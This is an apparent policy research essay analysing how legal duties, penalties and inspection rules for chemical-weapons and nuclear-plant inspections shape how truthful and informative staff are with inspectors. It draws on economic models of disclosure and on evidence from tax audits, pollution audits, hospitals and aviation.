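| Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | More than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours before they reach the site | 96 hours | 2 per site per year |
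| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | More than 200 tonnes | 120 hours before they reach the site | 24 hours | 2 per site per year |
| Other organic chemicals | More than 200 tonnes | 120 hours before they reach the site | 24 hours | 2 per site per year |

The last two types of site also share a national limit of 20 inspections a year, so a phosgene plant may go for years without being inspected.

BIS leads the visit and escorts the foreign inspectors throughout, and an FBI agent must also accompany them. Congress barred employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from joining, presumably so that owners would not fear a treaty visit turning into an ordinary regulatory inspection.

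The Act also protects trade secrets. Unless the Convention requires it, inspectors may not look at information such as pricing, research or personnel data. Samples cannot leave the country for analysis. An owner who can show initial evidence that an inspector took or leaked proprietary information can sue the United States for compensation, and the government then has to disprove the claim.

### Refusing consent

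Under section 305 of the Act, the government must first ask the owner to consent to an inspection, and the owner may lawfully refuse "for any reason or no reason". The Act also forbids agencies to make contractors waive their constitutional rights for the sake of the treaty, so a company keeps this right when it signs a government contract.

Refusing consent gains a plant little time in practice. The OPCW notifies the State Department, which has about six hours to send the plant a written notice. BIS separately asks for the plant's consent, and seeks an administrative warrant if the plant has not agreed within four hours of receiving the request. A phosgene plant gets five days' notice, which should usually give BIS enough time to obtain the warrant before the inspectors arrive.

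The government can get a warrant for a routine inspection without suspecting the plant of anything. Its affidavit must show that the treaty is in force, that the site has to report data and is open to inspection, and that the OPCW chose it by the proper procedure, which for a phosgene plant means weighted random selection. It must also state the purpose, scope and dates of the visit and show that the inspection would stay within the yearly limits. If it does, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant. The judge hears only the government, so the owner normally cannot contest the warrant beforehand.

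The rules are much stricter for a challenge inspection, which another member of the treaty requests because it suspects a violation. The plant again has four hours to respond. If it refuses, BIS helps the Justice Department seek a criminal search warrant, for which a judge must find probable cause to believe that someone has violated the Act. A foreign government's suspicion may not meet that standard. The United States could then be unable to give inspectors the requested access because a judge had properly refused the warrant.

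### Impeding an authorised inspection

Section 306 of the Act, codified at 22 U.S.C. § 6726 (*Prohibited acts relating to inspections*), makes it unlawful for anyone to wilfully keep inspectors out or stop them from inspecting. It also forbids anyone to wilfully disrupt or delay their work, or "otherwise impede" it. Both prohibitions apply only to an inspection "authorized by this Act".

Refusing an inspection breaks the law only if the inspection is authorised. A manager may therefore withhold consent when there is no warrant, but if she keeps the gate locked after a judge has issued one, she is unlawfully refusing an authorised inspection.

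A court would probably not accept that Monday's refusal is unlawful too. The State Department has to authorise every inspection before it takes place, so a prosecutor could argue that the Act has authorised the inspection as soon as the notice goes out. But on this reading the manager would commit an offence by doing what section 305 allows.

The outcome is less clear if the manager consents and then changes her mind. An owner who consents agrees to give inspectors access to any area, item or record they need, and to let them interview staff. If the manager lets the team in and then refuses to open a storage building, she could say that she has withdrawn her consent and that the government must now get a warrant. BIS could answer that the inspection was already under way with her agreement and that she is obstructing it. Her position would be stronger if she objected that the inspectors did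 not need to see the building. She can raise that objection with the leader of the American host team, who decides whether a request is reasonable, instead of refusing access herself.

The manager may call her lawyer in the hours after a refusal. But if she shreds production records during that time so that the inspectors cannot see them, she may have committed the much more serious crime under section 1519, since she expects a federal agency to return with a warrant.

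### Fines and prison

The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* sets the civil penalty for impeding an inspection at up to $25,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The penalty for wilfully failing to keep a required record, submit a report or give access to records is up to $5,000. The eCFR's *Subpart C—Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements* lists the 2025 maximums, adjusted for inflation, as $48,119 and $9,624. White House budget director Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts for another year because a government shutdown had left a gap in the price data. BIS's *Part 719*, the Commerce Department's enforcement rules, still lists the original amounts from 1998.

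A company that locked its gates for four days could therefore owe about $192,000, too little to trouble a large chemical manufacturer. The government can also take the more direct step of asking a federal court to order the company to open its gates. Defying that order would be contempt of court.

In civil cases, BIS investigates and prepares the charges, and the State Department issues the formal notice. The company can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who decides on the balance of the evidence. The judge considers factors including how culpable the company was, whether it can pay and whether it had an internal compliance programme. Part 719 sets out this procedure but lists no cases, so it doesn't show how often the government has used it or how large a penalty it would seek.

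Anyone who violates section 306 "knowingly" can also go to prison for up to a year. The civil penalty already requires wilful conduct, and a person who acts wilfully normally knows what she is doing, so it is unclear what "knowingly" adds. The two words may differ when someone is reckless, because courts in civil cases often treat recklessness as wilful, much as the NRC treats careless disregard. A manager who sends home the only person with the key, without caring whether the inspectors will need him, might then owe a civil fine without having committed a crime.

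The maximum sentence for obstructing a bank examination is five years, compared with one year for obstructing a chemical weapons inspection under the Act. Part of the explanation is that the bank crime requires a corrupt purpose. A plant manager can violate section 306 by wilfully holding up an inspection for a fairly innocent reason, such as protecting a trade secret. But the one-year maximum also applies to a manager who does have a corrupt purpose.

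The low maximum matters less when a company is hiding the development or use of a chemical weapon. That is a separate crime, punishable by any number of years in prison, or by life imprisonment or death if someone is killed. Section 306 therefore matters most for companies that have no weapons but do not want foreigners in the plant.

Congress used nearly the same model for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives international nuclear inspectors wider access to American sites. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations of the Act subject to administrative and criminal enforcement proceedings* forbids people to wilfully refuse, disrupt, delay or impede that access, and BIS's *Part 784—Complementary Access* provides for consent or a warrant. The maximum civil penalty is slightly lower, at $39,106 per violation, according to the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary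 penalties*.

### Lying to a foreign inspector

The Act's provisions on inspections, reports and enforcement contain no rule against false answers. Suppose an OPCW inspector at the phosgene plant points to a closed building and asks the shift supervisor what is inside. The supervisor says it is empty, although he knows it holds a chemical the company should have declared, and the inspector moves on.

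In ordinary English the supervisor has impeded the inspection, so a prosecutor could rely on the words "otherwise impede". His lawyer would point out that these words follow "disrupt" and "delay", which suggest physical interference or wasted time, and that courts often use the specific words before a general phrase to interpret it. The Supreme Court read "tangible object" this way when it decided that section 1519 does not cover fish. Congress could also have mentioned lying expressly, as it did in its 1996 definition of "corruptly", which covers misleading statements. The prosecutor's reading is possible, but it would be a weak basis for a conviction.

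The false statements statute seems more likely to apply, because the lie need not be told to a federal official. The OPCW is not a federal agency, but BIS wrote the rules on what the plant must declare, leads the inspection and comments on the inspectors' findings. Afterwards it writes to the plant about any follow-up needed, such as an amended declaration. The contents of the building are therefore probably a matter within BIS's jurisdiction.

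The supervisor could also argue that his lie was not material, because it could influence only the OPCW. This argument is weak if a BIS escort was standing beside the inspector, because the host team's leader decides whether the inspectors may see other parts of the site, and a false answer about the building could affect that decision. If the supervisor spoke to the inspector out of the escort's hearing, the prosecutor would have to show that the answer could still have influenced BIS, perhaps through the inspectors' report. The case of the Kentucky water workers, who were convicted over readings they sent to a state agency, supports the prosecutor's position, but a state agency enforcing federal standards is closer to the federal government than an international body is.

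The supervisor's own understanding could also matter, since prosecutors accept that they must show he knew lying was unlawful. A supervisor who lies to an FBI agent will struggle to deny knowing this, but one who lies to a foreign inspector might plausibly say he thought American law did not cover the conversation. It seems to be an open question whether section 1001 covers such a lie. The drafters of a similar treaty on AI could avoid that question by including a rule on false answers in the domestic law.

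There is much less doubt about what the company tells the inspectors and the American host team together. Before the inspection begins, company representatives must brief them for up to three hours. The briefing must cover the scheduled chemicals on the site, "declared and undeclared", and any corrections to the company's declarations. A manager who knowingly leaves the building's contents out of the briefing may have concealed a material fact from federal officials, and prosecutors can point to the company's specific duty under the regulation to disclose it. Records also reach the inspectors through the host team, so a false document reaches federal officials before it reaches the OPCW.

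None of this amounts to the completeness duty that nuclear licensees owe. If the supervisor honestly believes that the building is empty, he has neither lied nor wilfully impeded anyone. The company may still have broken the rules on declaring its chemicals, but the Act imposes no penalty for his mistaken answer, even though that answer led the inspector away from the one building she needed to see.

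## How the duties make routine answers informative

An inspector learns something from an answer only if she would probably have heard a different one had the facts been different. If every engineer tells her the equipment is fine, including those whose equipment is broken, she learns nothing by asking. The legal duties can help because an engineer who falsely says "fine" risks a penalty, while one who says it truthfully faces almost no such risk.

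Suppose that 10 plants out of 100 have a serious defect and that their staff know about it. An inspector asks about the equipment at each plant, and staff at all 90 sound plants say "fine". Before she asks, any given plant has a 10% chance of a defect. How far a "fine" lowers that chance depends on what staff say at the other ten:

| Defective plants where staff say "fine" | Plants saying "fine" in total | Chance of a defect after a "fine" | Defects that staff admit |
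|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 8 | 98 | 8.2% | 2 |
| 5 | 95 | 5.3% | 5 |
| 2 | 92 | 2.2% | 8 |
| 0 | 90 | 0% | 10 |

If eight of the ten plants with defects lie, an answer of "fine" gives the inspector little information. If a legal duty cuts the eight to two, "fine" becomes fairly reassuring, and she also hears about eight defects instead of two. She can then spend her time differently, because checking the plants reported as "fine" would have turned up one defect for every 12 plants before the duty, but turns up one for every 46 afterwards.

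A duty will cut the number of liars only if the consequences of lying are serious enough and the regulator catches liars often enough. An inspector's regular presence mainly affects how often liars are caught.

### Talk without penalties

Inspectors can learn something from staff even when lying carries no penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a listener can learn in that situation. Economists call this cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by sending a message and the listener cannot verify it.

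In a simple version of their model, a manager knows his plant's condition, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (dangerous) to 1 (perfect). The inspector wants to treat the plant according to its true condition, but the manager wants her to treat it as slightly better, say by 0.1. He cannot credibly report an exact score, because he would always add a little and she would always subtract it.

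A cruder report can still be informative. Suppose the manager says only whether the plant is below or above 0.3. If he says "below", the inspector treats it as 0.15, the middle of that range, and if he says "above", she treats it as 0.65. A manager whose plant is at exactly 0.3 would like her to treat it as 0.4, which is equally far from both, so he gains nothing by lying. Managers of worse plants prefer the lower response and managers of better plants prefer the higher one, so all of them tell the truth. But if the manager wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the inspector can't believe anything he says.

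Plant managers don't want accidents either, so their interests usually overlap a good deal with the inspector's. In the model, the answers they give without the threat of legal penalties are least useful when the truth would be most expensive for them, for example when it would mean shutting down in winter, as at Davis-Besse. Penalties therefore add the most in those cases.

### How large a penalty has to be

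Let *G* be what someone gains by lying rather than telling the truth, *p* the chance that the regulator catches the lie, and *F* the penalty. A person who cares only about the expected result will tell the truth if *p* × *F* is greater than *G*. (If getting caught also wipes out the gain, a somewhat smaller penalty will do.)

By this test, the NRC's fines look too small to deter much. The NRC proposed fining Entergy $55,000 over the River Bend permits. If it caught one such lie in ten, a fine of that size would deter only lies worth less than $5,500. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in $960,000 a day. At the same rate of detection, deterring a lie that saved one day's revenue would require a fine of more than $9.6 million.

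A firm has more to lose than the fine, though. The NRC can also order a shutdown, suspend the licence or inspect much more closely, and *F* should include these consequences. A lie can cause trouble long after it seems to have worked, because the Enforcement Policy text that Wright approved lets the agency reopen a closed case if someone gave it incomplete or inaccurate information that would have been material to the outcome.

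The calculation is different for an engineer answering a question in the corridor. She might gain an easier afternoon by falsely saying that a valve passed its test. If she values that at $1,000 and would lose $200,000 by being dismissed, even a 1% chance of being caught should deter her. This supports placing duties on individuals as well as firms. The argument is weaker when her manager would reward the lie or punish the truth, because she then gains much more by lying.

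A regulator can also make lying less attractive by being lenient with firms that tell the truth. *G* is what a firm gains by lying successfully instead of telling the truth, so a firm that expects a heavy fine for an honest report has more reason to hide the problem. The NRC often issues a notice of violation without a fine when a firm corrects the problem promptly and thoroughly, which reduces *G* without raising *F*.

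### Twenty chances to catch the same lie

Suppose an inspector has a 10% chance of exposing a lie each time she checks something related to it. After 20 independent checks, the chance that the lie is still undetected is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The chance of detection has risen from 10% after one check to about 88%, so the penalty needed to deter the lie falls from ten times the gain from lying to about 1.14 times.

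The best argument for keeping inspectors on site is that a resident inspector may pass the same valve for years, while a visiting team may check it once and leave.

However, the 12% figure holds only if the checks are independent, and they often aren't. If a supervisor has falsified the test record and the inspector consults that record 20 times, she has made only one independent check, and the lie still has a 90% chance of going undetected.

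Some lies are also much better hidden than others. Suppose half of them are undetectable by the inspector's methods, and she has a 20% chance per check of exposing each of the rest. Her average chance on the first check is still 10%. But after 20 checks she has caught nearly all the detectable lies and none of the others, so about 51% remain undetected, and more checks of the same kind would expose very few of them.

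Checks are more informative when they draw on different sources. The NRC's *§ 19.15 Consultation with workers during inspections* lets inspectors talk privately with workers as much as they think an effective inspection requires. It also lets any worker privately tell an inspector about a past or present condition that the worker has reason to believe contributed to a violation. If a supervisor says the crew tested the valve on Tuesday, the inspector can ask two members of the crew separately. A supervisor who knows this would have to persuade both to lie, and either might reveal the lie later, perhaps after a falling-out. The OCC learned of Rabobank's hidden assessment in a similar way, when one executive mentioned it at a meeting.

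Talking to workers privately doesn't guarantee that their accounts are independent. A crew that has agreed on a story will repeat it, and people who work together may all believe the same mistake. A resident inspector who has heard the same explanation of a stain on the floor for five years may also stop asking about it, which makes her repeated checks less informative than a newcomer's first.

### Keeping the inspector's arrival quiet

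An inspector can also check what people say by watching them work, but this is less useful if they know she is coming. A crew that skips steps when alone can follow every step while she is there. She would then see careful work whether or not the crew was normally careful, and would learn as little as she does from a "fine" that everyone gives.

The NRC bans warnings that an inspector has arrived, in section 50.70(b)(4) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). A nuclear power plant must ensure that its employees and contractors do not announce "or otherwise communicate" an authorised inspector's arrival and presence to others at the site, unless the inspector specifically asks them to (FindLaw, *§ 10.50.70 Inspections*). The preceding paragraph of the regulation gives inspectors unfettered access on the same terms as regular employees. The ban was still in force in February 2026, according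 to CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations. The eCFR lists a similar ban for facilities holding large amounts of unirradiated weapons-usable nuclear material.

The NRC proposed the rule for power plants in March 1988. An entry in the NRC's *Forwards draft documents re proposed policy statement & proposed rule change* (2024), a set of papers from the rulemaking, says the aim was to let inspectors observe ongoing work without advance notice to the plant. The agency said employees had compromised unannounced inspections by telling others that an inspector was there.

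A dozen companies with reactor licences objected through their lawyer. Silberg (1988), in *Proposed Rule*, complained that the NRC had not described these incidents properly and called the proposal a "regulatory muzzle". He gave the example of a resident inspector who phones the security desk to ask whether a colleague from the regional office has arrived. If the colleague is there, the guard would break the rule by saying so and could be charged with making a false statement for saying no. Silberg also argued that managers responsible for a plant's safety should know who is inside it, and that the plant must account for everyone on site in an emergency.

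The telephone call is probably the easiest problem to solve, since the NRC has no reason to punish a guard for answering one of its own inspectors. Silberg's example of a manager who asks whether any inspectors are on site is harder. Silberg thought the rule would force staff to lie. A guard could instead decline to answer, but he must do so whether or not an inspector is there. If he declines only when one is, the manager will soon understand what a refusal means.

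Silberg suggested that the rule apply only to deliberate announcements across much of the plant, and only after the inspector had clearly asked for secrecy. It would not cover one-to-one conversations or last for an unreasonable length of time. The rule in force contains none of these limits. Exempting one-to-one conversations would have left a large gap, because a guard can warn a crew with a single telephone call.

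Suppose a contractor sees an inspector on the stairs and radios his friends that the NRC is on its way down, so everyone is wearing the right gloves when she arrives. The contractor has communicated her presence, and the plant has failed to prevent it. The NRC's policy is to hold licensees responsible for their contractors' actions, so it can cite the plant even if managers had trained everyone not to announce inspectors. If the contractor knowingly ignored the ban, he may also have breached the deliberate misconduct rule.

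These warnings can undo much of the benefit of repeated contact. If staff are warned of half of the inspector's 20 checks and hide the problem each time, only the other ten can expose the lie. The chance that it goes undetected rises from 12% to 35%.

The rule protects a resident inspector's ability to turn up at a particular pump without warning, even though everybody at the plant knows that she works there and many will recognise her from a distance. It matters most for work that staff can tidy up in a few minutes, and less for something like a cracked pipe, which will look the same whether or not someone has radioed ahead.

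### What silence means

So far the staff have always answered the question. They may also leave things out, and an inspector has to decide how to interpret those omissions.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that silence can reveal a lot. In their models, a seller who knows how good a product is can prove it at no cost or say nothing, but can't lie.

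If five plants with safety margins of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% all keep quiet, the regulator assumes that each has the average margin, 30%. The two best plants then have a reason to publish their figures. Once they do, the average of the three silent plants falls to 20%, so the plant with 30% publishes too. The average of the last two is 15%, so the plant with 20% follows. Only the worst plant is left, and the regulator can infer from its silence that its margin is 10%. Economists call this process unravelling.

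Unravelling requires a ban on lying, which a penalty for false statements partly supplies, but not a duty to disclose. It also requires a regulator who assumes the worst about anyone who keeps quiet, which is unreasonable in ordinary conversation. An engineer describing a repair leaves out hundreds of details, most of them harmless, and an inspector who treated each omission as a sign of wrongdoing would get nothing done.

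The completeness duty solves some of this problem. If the engineer must include everything material, her account of the repair implies that nothing else about it matters to the inspector. The inspector can rely on an omission much as she would on a statement, because the plant may face a penalty if it misleads her. She doesn't have to think of every question, such as whether the crew worked the valve loose before testing it.

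But she can draw this conclusion only if the engineer would have known about the problem. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied what happens when the listener can't tell whether the other side has any information. People can then hide bad news by keeping quiet, because the listener may think they have nothing to report.

Suppose now that staff have tested the equipment at only 60 of the 100 plants. The tests found six of the 10 defects, and the other four are at untested plants. The 54 plants with good results announce them, which leaves 46 silent plants. Ten of those have a defect, so a silent plant has a 22% chance of having one. If the regulator knew which plants had run the test, it could go straight to the six that are withholding bad results. Without that knowledge, it can't distinguish them from the 40 plants that have no results to announce.

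The completeness duty may oblige the six to disclose their results when they describe the equipment to an inspector. But the regulator can enforce the duty only if it discovers that they ran the test. The best evidence is usually a record that somebody else made, such as a work order, a contractor's invoice or an entry in the control room log.

### The incentive not to look

If a firm must disclose the problems it finds, it may decide to look for fewer of them. Suppose a pump has a 10% chance of a hidden crack, and an examination costs $50,000. If the firm finds a crack and can repair it quietly at the next planned shutdown, the crack costs it $1 million. If it must tell the regulator, which may order an immediate shutdown, the crack costs $3 million. If nobody looks, a crack eventually costs the firm $2 million on average.

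Without the duty, the examination is worthwhile because it costs $50,000 and has a 10% chance of saving $1 million, an average benefit of $100,000. With the duty, finding a crack costs the firm $1 million more than not knowing about it. The examination now costs $150,000 on average and has no benefit, so a firm that aims only to save money will skip it. People living near the plant may be worse off than if the duty had never existed.

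Ignorance also makes honest answers less informative. In the first table, under a duty that still left staff at two defective plants lying, a plant reported as "fine" had a 2.2% chance of a defect. Suppose a stricter duty ends all lying, but staff at six of the ten defective plants have stopped looking for defects and sincerely say "fine". The chance of a defect after a "fine" is then 6 in 96, or 6.3%, which leaves the inspector worse informed than under the weaker duty.

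The law does little about this. A 10% chance of a crack is too low for the firm's ignorance to count as deliberate, and the duty to volunteer information does not cover a problem the firm never identified.

The more direct remedy is to require the test. Nuclear plants must test much of their important equipment on a schedule and keep the results. A missing result is a violation that an inspector can pursue, so the firm can't gain much by claiming ignorance. This works for dangers that the regulator understands well enough to specify a test. Discovering a new danger, like the nozzle cracks that operators found in 2001, depends on people who are curious about things that nobody has told them to examine.

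An inspector can also ask a more specific question. An engineer who has never examined a pump can sincerely answer "yes" to "Is the pump all right?" If the inspector asks "When did you last examine it, and what did you find?", that engineer must either admit to not having looked or tell a lie that the maintenance records could expose. A truthful answer therefore shows whether the engineer has a good result or no result, and if there is none, the inspector knows where to look next.

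### Evidence that checking makes people more honest

Nobody seems to have measured how much these duties change what on-site regulators learn. Comparing the years before and after the nuclear completeness rule was introduced in 1987 wouldn't isolate the effect, because the NRC said that firms already owed the main duty. A researcher could compare licensees with reactor vendors, who don't owe that duty, but the two groups differ in many other ways. A count of the problems that firms admit would also be hard to interpret, since it rises when staff become more honest and when equipment gets worse.

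Experiments in other fields suggest that people report more truthfully when someone is likely to check. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed the auditors' pay as well as the chance of getting caught, so it cannot show how much the repeat measurements achieved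 alone.

Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner and colleagues ran an experiment with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers (*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, 2011). They found almost no evasion on income that an employer or bank had also reported, but a good deal on income that only the taxpayer reported. Letters threatening an audit led people to declare more of this self-reported income but had no effect on the other income they declared.

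The Danish taxpayers had a legal duty to report both kinds of income honestly. Much of the difference seems to have come from whether the authority could check their answers against another source. Tax returns differ from informal conversations at a plant, but if plant staff behave similarly, an inspector can rely most on answers she could have found in someone else's records. She can rely least on answers about things nobody wrote down, such as how the crew handled the valve before its test, and she has little other evidence about those.

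## Whether fear of liability makes staff less candid

Information that nobody wrote down is also the easiest to withhold. An engineer who worries about legal trouble can stop mentioning how the crew handled a valve, and the inspector may never learn that she left something out. Critics of broad truthfulness duties expect this to happen often, because staff can't be sure that what they say is right, the law may punish them or their employer if it is wrong, and saying nothing is safer. Such a duty could therefore reduce what inspectors learn.

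### Mistakes, punishment and silence

Staff are often uncertain. An engineer asked about a noisy pump may know last month's vibration reading and have a hunch about the cause. The hunch is less reliable than the reading but may be more useful to the inspector. She can offer it honestly by saying "I think a bearing is wearing, but nobody has looked," which is true even if the bearing turns out to be sound. Her uncertainty is therefore a reason to hedge, and a reason to keep quiet only if she doubts that the inspector will remember the hedge.

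The risk of punishment depends on who is speaking. Honest mistakes aren't crimes, and the NRC does not normally act on a spoken one unless it came from an official of the firm, which includes supervisors. While the agency was drafting this policy, Davis (1987), who ran its regional office in Illinois, objected in *Material False Statement (MFS) Rule* that a foreman handling radioactive waste who deliberately gave incomplete information would get the same severity level as a company president who did. Foremen probably talk to resident inspectors more than presidents do, so the policy puts extra legal risk on some of the inspectors' best sources.

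An engineer may also fear her employer. A firm that has to answer a notice of violation might discipline whoever caused it, even if that person faces no legal penalty.

Justice Ginsburg raised a different worry in *Brogan*, in which a union officer falsely denied taking money. She agreed that section 1001 covered his denial, but wrote separately about the power this gives investigators. An agent who can't prove the original offence can surprise a suspect with a question the agent already knows the answer to, and a false denial is then a new crime. The agents didn't tell Brogan that lying to them was a crime until after he had made his denial.

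A resident inspector who already has a failed test record could likewise question an engineer about the test to catch a lie. She has less reason to, since she will soon need the engineer's help again. The tactic also catches only people who lie, so it gives an honest employee much less reason to refuse to talk than one with something to hide.

Silence can also be risky. Refusing to answer an inspector's direct question gives her a reason to look for herself, and leaving out something material can breach the duty of completeness. An engineer who says "I'll check and call you this afternoon" takes almost no legal risk, as long as he does call.

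The argument that fear of liability makes staff less candid is stronger when the inspector has not asked a question. An engineer who doesn't mention a hunch about a bearing has made no statement that could be false. The firm rarely has to report the hunch either, because it must volunteer only what it has itself recognised as significant. Fear of liability should therefore mostly reduce volunteered remarks, which are a large part of what makes routine contact with inspectors useful.

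### The NRC narrows its harshest label

After the North Anna decision, the NRC could call even an innocent error in conversation a "material false statement". In March 1984 the agency asked the public whether its emphasis on such statements had improved communication or had "a chilling effect" (Federal Register, 1987). Twenty-nine organisations and individuals replied. Many said that the label was discouraging the conversations firms had with the NRC every day, by telephone or with on-site inspectors.

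Concern about how the NRC used punishment was not limited to false statements. In about 1981 a group of utilities quoted the NRC's acknowledgement to Congress that it needed a "better balance" between sanctions and their effects on staff morale. ACRS's *Report on the General Statement of Policy and Procedure for Enforcement Actions* (1984), from the NRC's expert advisers on reactor safety, criticised the "almost exclusive emphasis" on punishment in the NRC's enforcement policy.

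The NRC set up an outside committee to review that policy. Its chairman, E. P. Wilkinson, told the NRC in December 1984 that the committee would ask whether the treatment of false statements encouraged "candid, complete and timely information". It heard 46 witnesses from the NRC's staff, licensees, industry groups, and law and consulting firms.

The committee reported in November 1985 that using the label for innocent errors "will ultimately, if it has not already, impede the flow of information". It found especially clear evidence of growing pressure to limit spoken communication. It also found that the label lowered staff morale and made it harder for utilities to recruit and keep capable people. A firm could not tell what it had to disclose to avoid a citation for an omission, so its liability was "uncontrollable".

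This evidence is testimony, much of it from companies that stood to gain from a milder policy, and nobody counted conversations before and after a citation. The phrase "if it has not already" suggests that the committee wasn't sure how much information the NRC had lost. But if company managers were telling staff to talk less, the inspectors were losing information whatever the managers' motives.

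The committee wanted the NRC to keep the label for written statements and sworn testimony that someone knew to be wrong or made with careless disregard, and to cite other errors under a different name. Committee members thought this would not weaken deterrence, because the NRC could still impose an equally heavy fine. Knuth (1985), who headed a consulting firm, had suggested a similar category called "truth in reporting" in *Additional Comments on NRC Enforcement Policy*. Knuth wanted the penalties to depend on fault and the Justice Department not to be involved.

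The NRC agreed that the label was too crude. It said that a policy was against the agency's own interests if it made firms concentrate on "limiting and qualifying what they say" to avoid being accused of lying. From 1987 it reserved the label for egregious cases with an element of intent. The committee had recommended excluding unsworn speech, but the NRC did not do so. Congressman Sam Gejdenson had worried that it would, and Zech (1986), then the NRC's chairman, told him that the commissioners had instructed staff to keep applying the label to some unsworn statements.

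A few commenters opposed the change because they thought the label's harshness gave firms more incentive to report fully and on time. The NRC responded, in the papers that Chilk circulated, that most people equate a "material false statement" with a lie, and that reserving the term would reduce the risk of people withholding information because they feared the label.

Both sides could be right, since a harsh label can make staff prepare documents more carefully but talk to inspectors less. A firm can spend weeks checking a licence application, but the only sure way to prevent errors in casual conversation is to discourage it. The argument for a milder label is therefore stronger for speech than for documents, though the NRC made the label milder for both.

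### What the NRC had punished

Zech's letter included a list of every case in which the NRC had taken action over a material false statement. It has 25 entries, starting with North Anna. The NRC proposed or imposed fines in 15 of them, issued only a notice of violation in seven, and relied on orders in the other three. Spoken statements featured in five:

| Firm | Subject of the false statements | Result |
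|---|---|---|
| Pacific Gas & Electric | Company representatives said at a 1981 meeting that they had not received drafts of a report | Notice of violation, no fine |
| Nebraska Public Power District | Whether a plant's emergency warning system worked | $100,000 fine for one statement, after the NRC had first alleged three |
| American Testing Laboratories | The laboratory manager wilfully made false statements to an inspector during an inspection | Licence suspended, then revoked |
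| Pittsburgh Testing Labs | Inspectors heard and read false statements about unqualified radiographers and work at an unlicensed site | Radiation safety officer removed from licensed work; $28,000 fine |
| Nuclear Pharmacy | Tests of radioactive drugs, and patients' exposure to contaminated ones | $30,000 fine |

None of these entries describes an employee misremembering something in a casual conversation with a resident inspector. The descriptions are short, and some of the speakers may have made honest mistakes, but the subjects were serious and two of the conversations took place during formal presentations or inspections. A plant engineer in 1985 who stopped talking casually with the resident inspector for fear of a citation was probably overestimating the risk.

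Cases about written statements give firms more cause for concern. For example, the NRC cited the company building the Perry plant in Ohio for an incomplete answer about its use of herbicides and their possible effects on an endangered species. A firm that saw this might reasonably worry that the agency would treat almost any omission as material.

Committee members recognised that citations for omissions were rare, but said firms felt vulnerable everywhere. A rule can discourage people from talking even if the regulator almost never enforces it, because fear depends on what people expect to happen. The small number of cases involving spoken statements doesn't show that the label was harmless, because people who had already stopped talking would not be among them.

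### When honest staff go quiet too

The effect of fear on an inspector depends on who stops talking. In the earlier example, 10 plants out of 100 have a serious defect, and a legal duty leads staff at eight of the ten to admit it while two still lie. Suppose fear of making a mistake now silences half of the 90 sound plants. It also silences four of the defective plants that would have owned up:

| | Plants saying "fine" | Chance of a defect after a "fine" | Silent plants | Chance of a defect after silence | Defects that staff admit |
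|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 98 | 8.2% | 0 | – | 2 |
| Duty without fear | 92 | 2.2% | 0 | – | 8 |
| Duty with fear | 47 | 4.3% | 49 | 8.2% | 4 |

Fear halves the number of admitted defects to four, though that is still more than the two the inspector would hear about if there were no duty. On these figures, fear removes two-thirds of the duty's benefit in admitted defects. She also learns very little from silence, because the chance of a defect at a silent plant is 8.2% (4 in 49), close to the 10% she started with. "Fine" is less reassuring than before, because fewer sound plants say it while the two liars still do.

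If fear silenced the same four defective plants but only five sound ones, 4 in 9 silent plants (44%) would have a defect, and the inspector would know to focus on them. When honest staff also stay silent, it is harder for the inspector to tell which plants are defective. A company lawyer who tells everyone to say as little as possible, whether or not they have anything to hide, has the same effect.

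### Evidence from hospitals and aviation

Researchers have studied punishment and reporting mostly in hospitals, where staff are supposed to report errors and near misses. *Clinical incident reporting behaviors and associated factors among health professionals* describes a survey of 291 staff at an Ethiopian hospital. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of reporting incidents among staff who feared a legal penalty were about a third of those among staff who did not. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.13 to 0.82. Complaints about a lack of feedback had an almost identical association with reporting.

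Fear of administrative sanctions and legal penalties also predicted reporting behaviour in *Incident Reporting Behaviours and Associated Factors among Nurses*, a study at another Ethiopian hospital. Neither survey shows that fear caused the difference in reporting. Staff who rarely report incidents may cite fear because it is a more acceptable reason than not making the effort.

In *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, 59.1% of nurses said an explicit no-blame policy would help them report, and 58.6% said the same of anonymous or confidential reporting, compared with 48.7% for shorter forms. The study cites another hospital where an anonymous, confidential electronic system was associated with a 33.6% increase in incident reports, though the move to electronic reporting may also have helped. It adds that evidence on how to make staff feel safe to speak up is mixed.

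Punishment is only one of many influences on whether staff report incidents. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* reviewed 110 articles and counted 372 mentions of factors that encouraged reporting. Non-punitive policies accounted for 22 of these and feedback for 29. These counts measure how often researchers mentioned each factor, not how large its effect was. A reform may also take years to change people's habits. In interviews for *Incident reporting systems*, some long-serving nurses still associated reporting with blame after their hospital had replaced the paper system that gave them that impression.

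Aviation regulators have gone further and offered immunity. American pilots had been wary of reporting safety problems directly to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports from pilots and others on the FAA's behalf, removing names before passing on the information. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the penalty, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. Resident inspectors face the same difficulty, because they both hear staff's concerns and enforce the rules.

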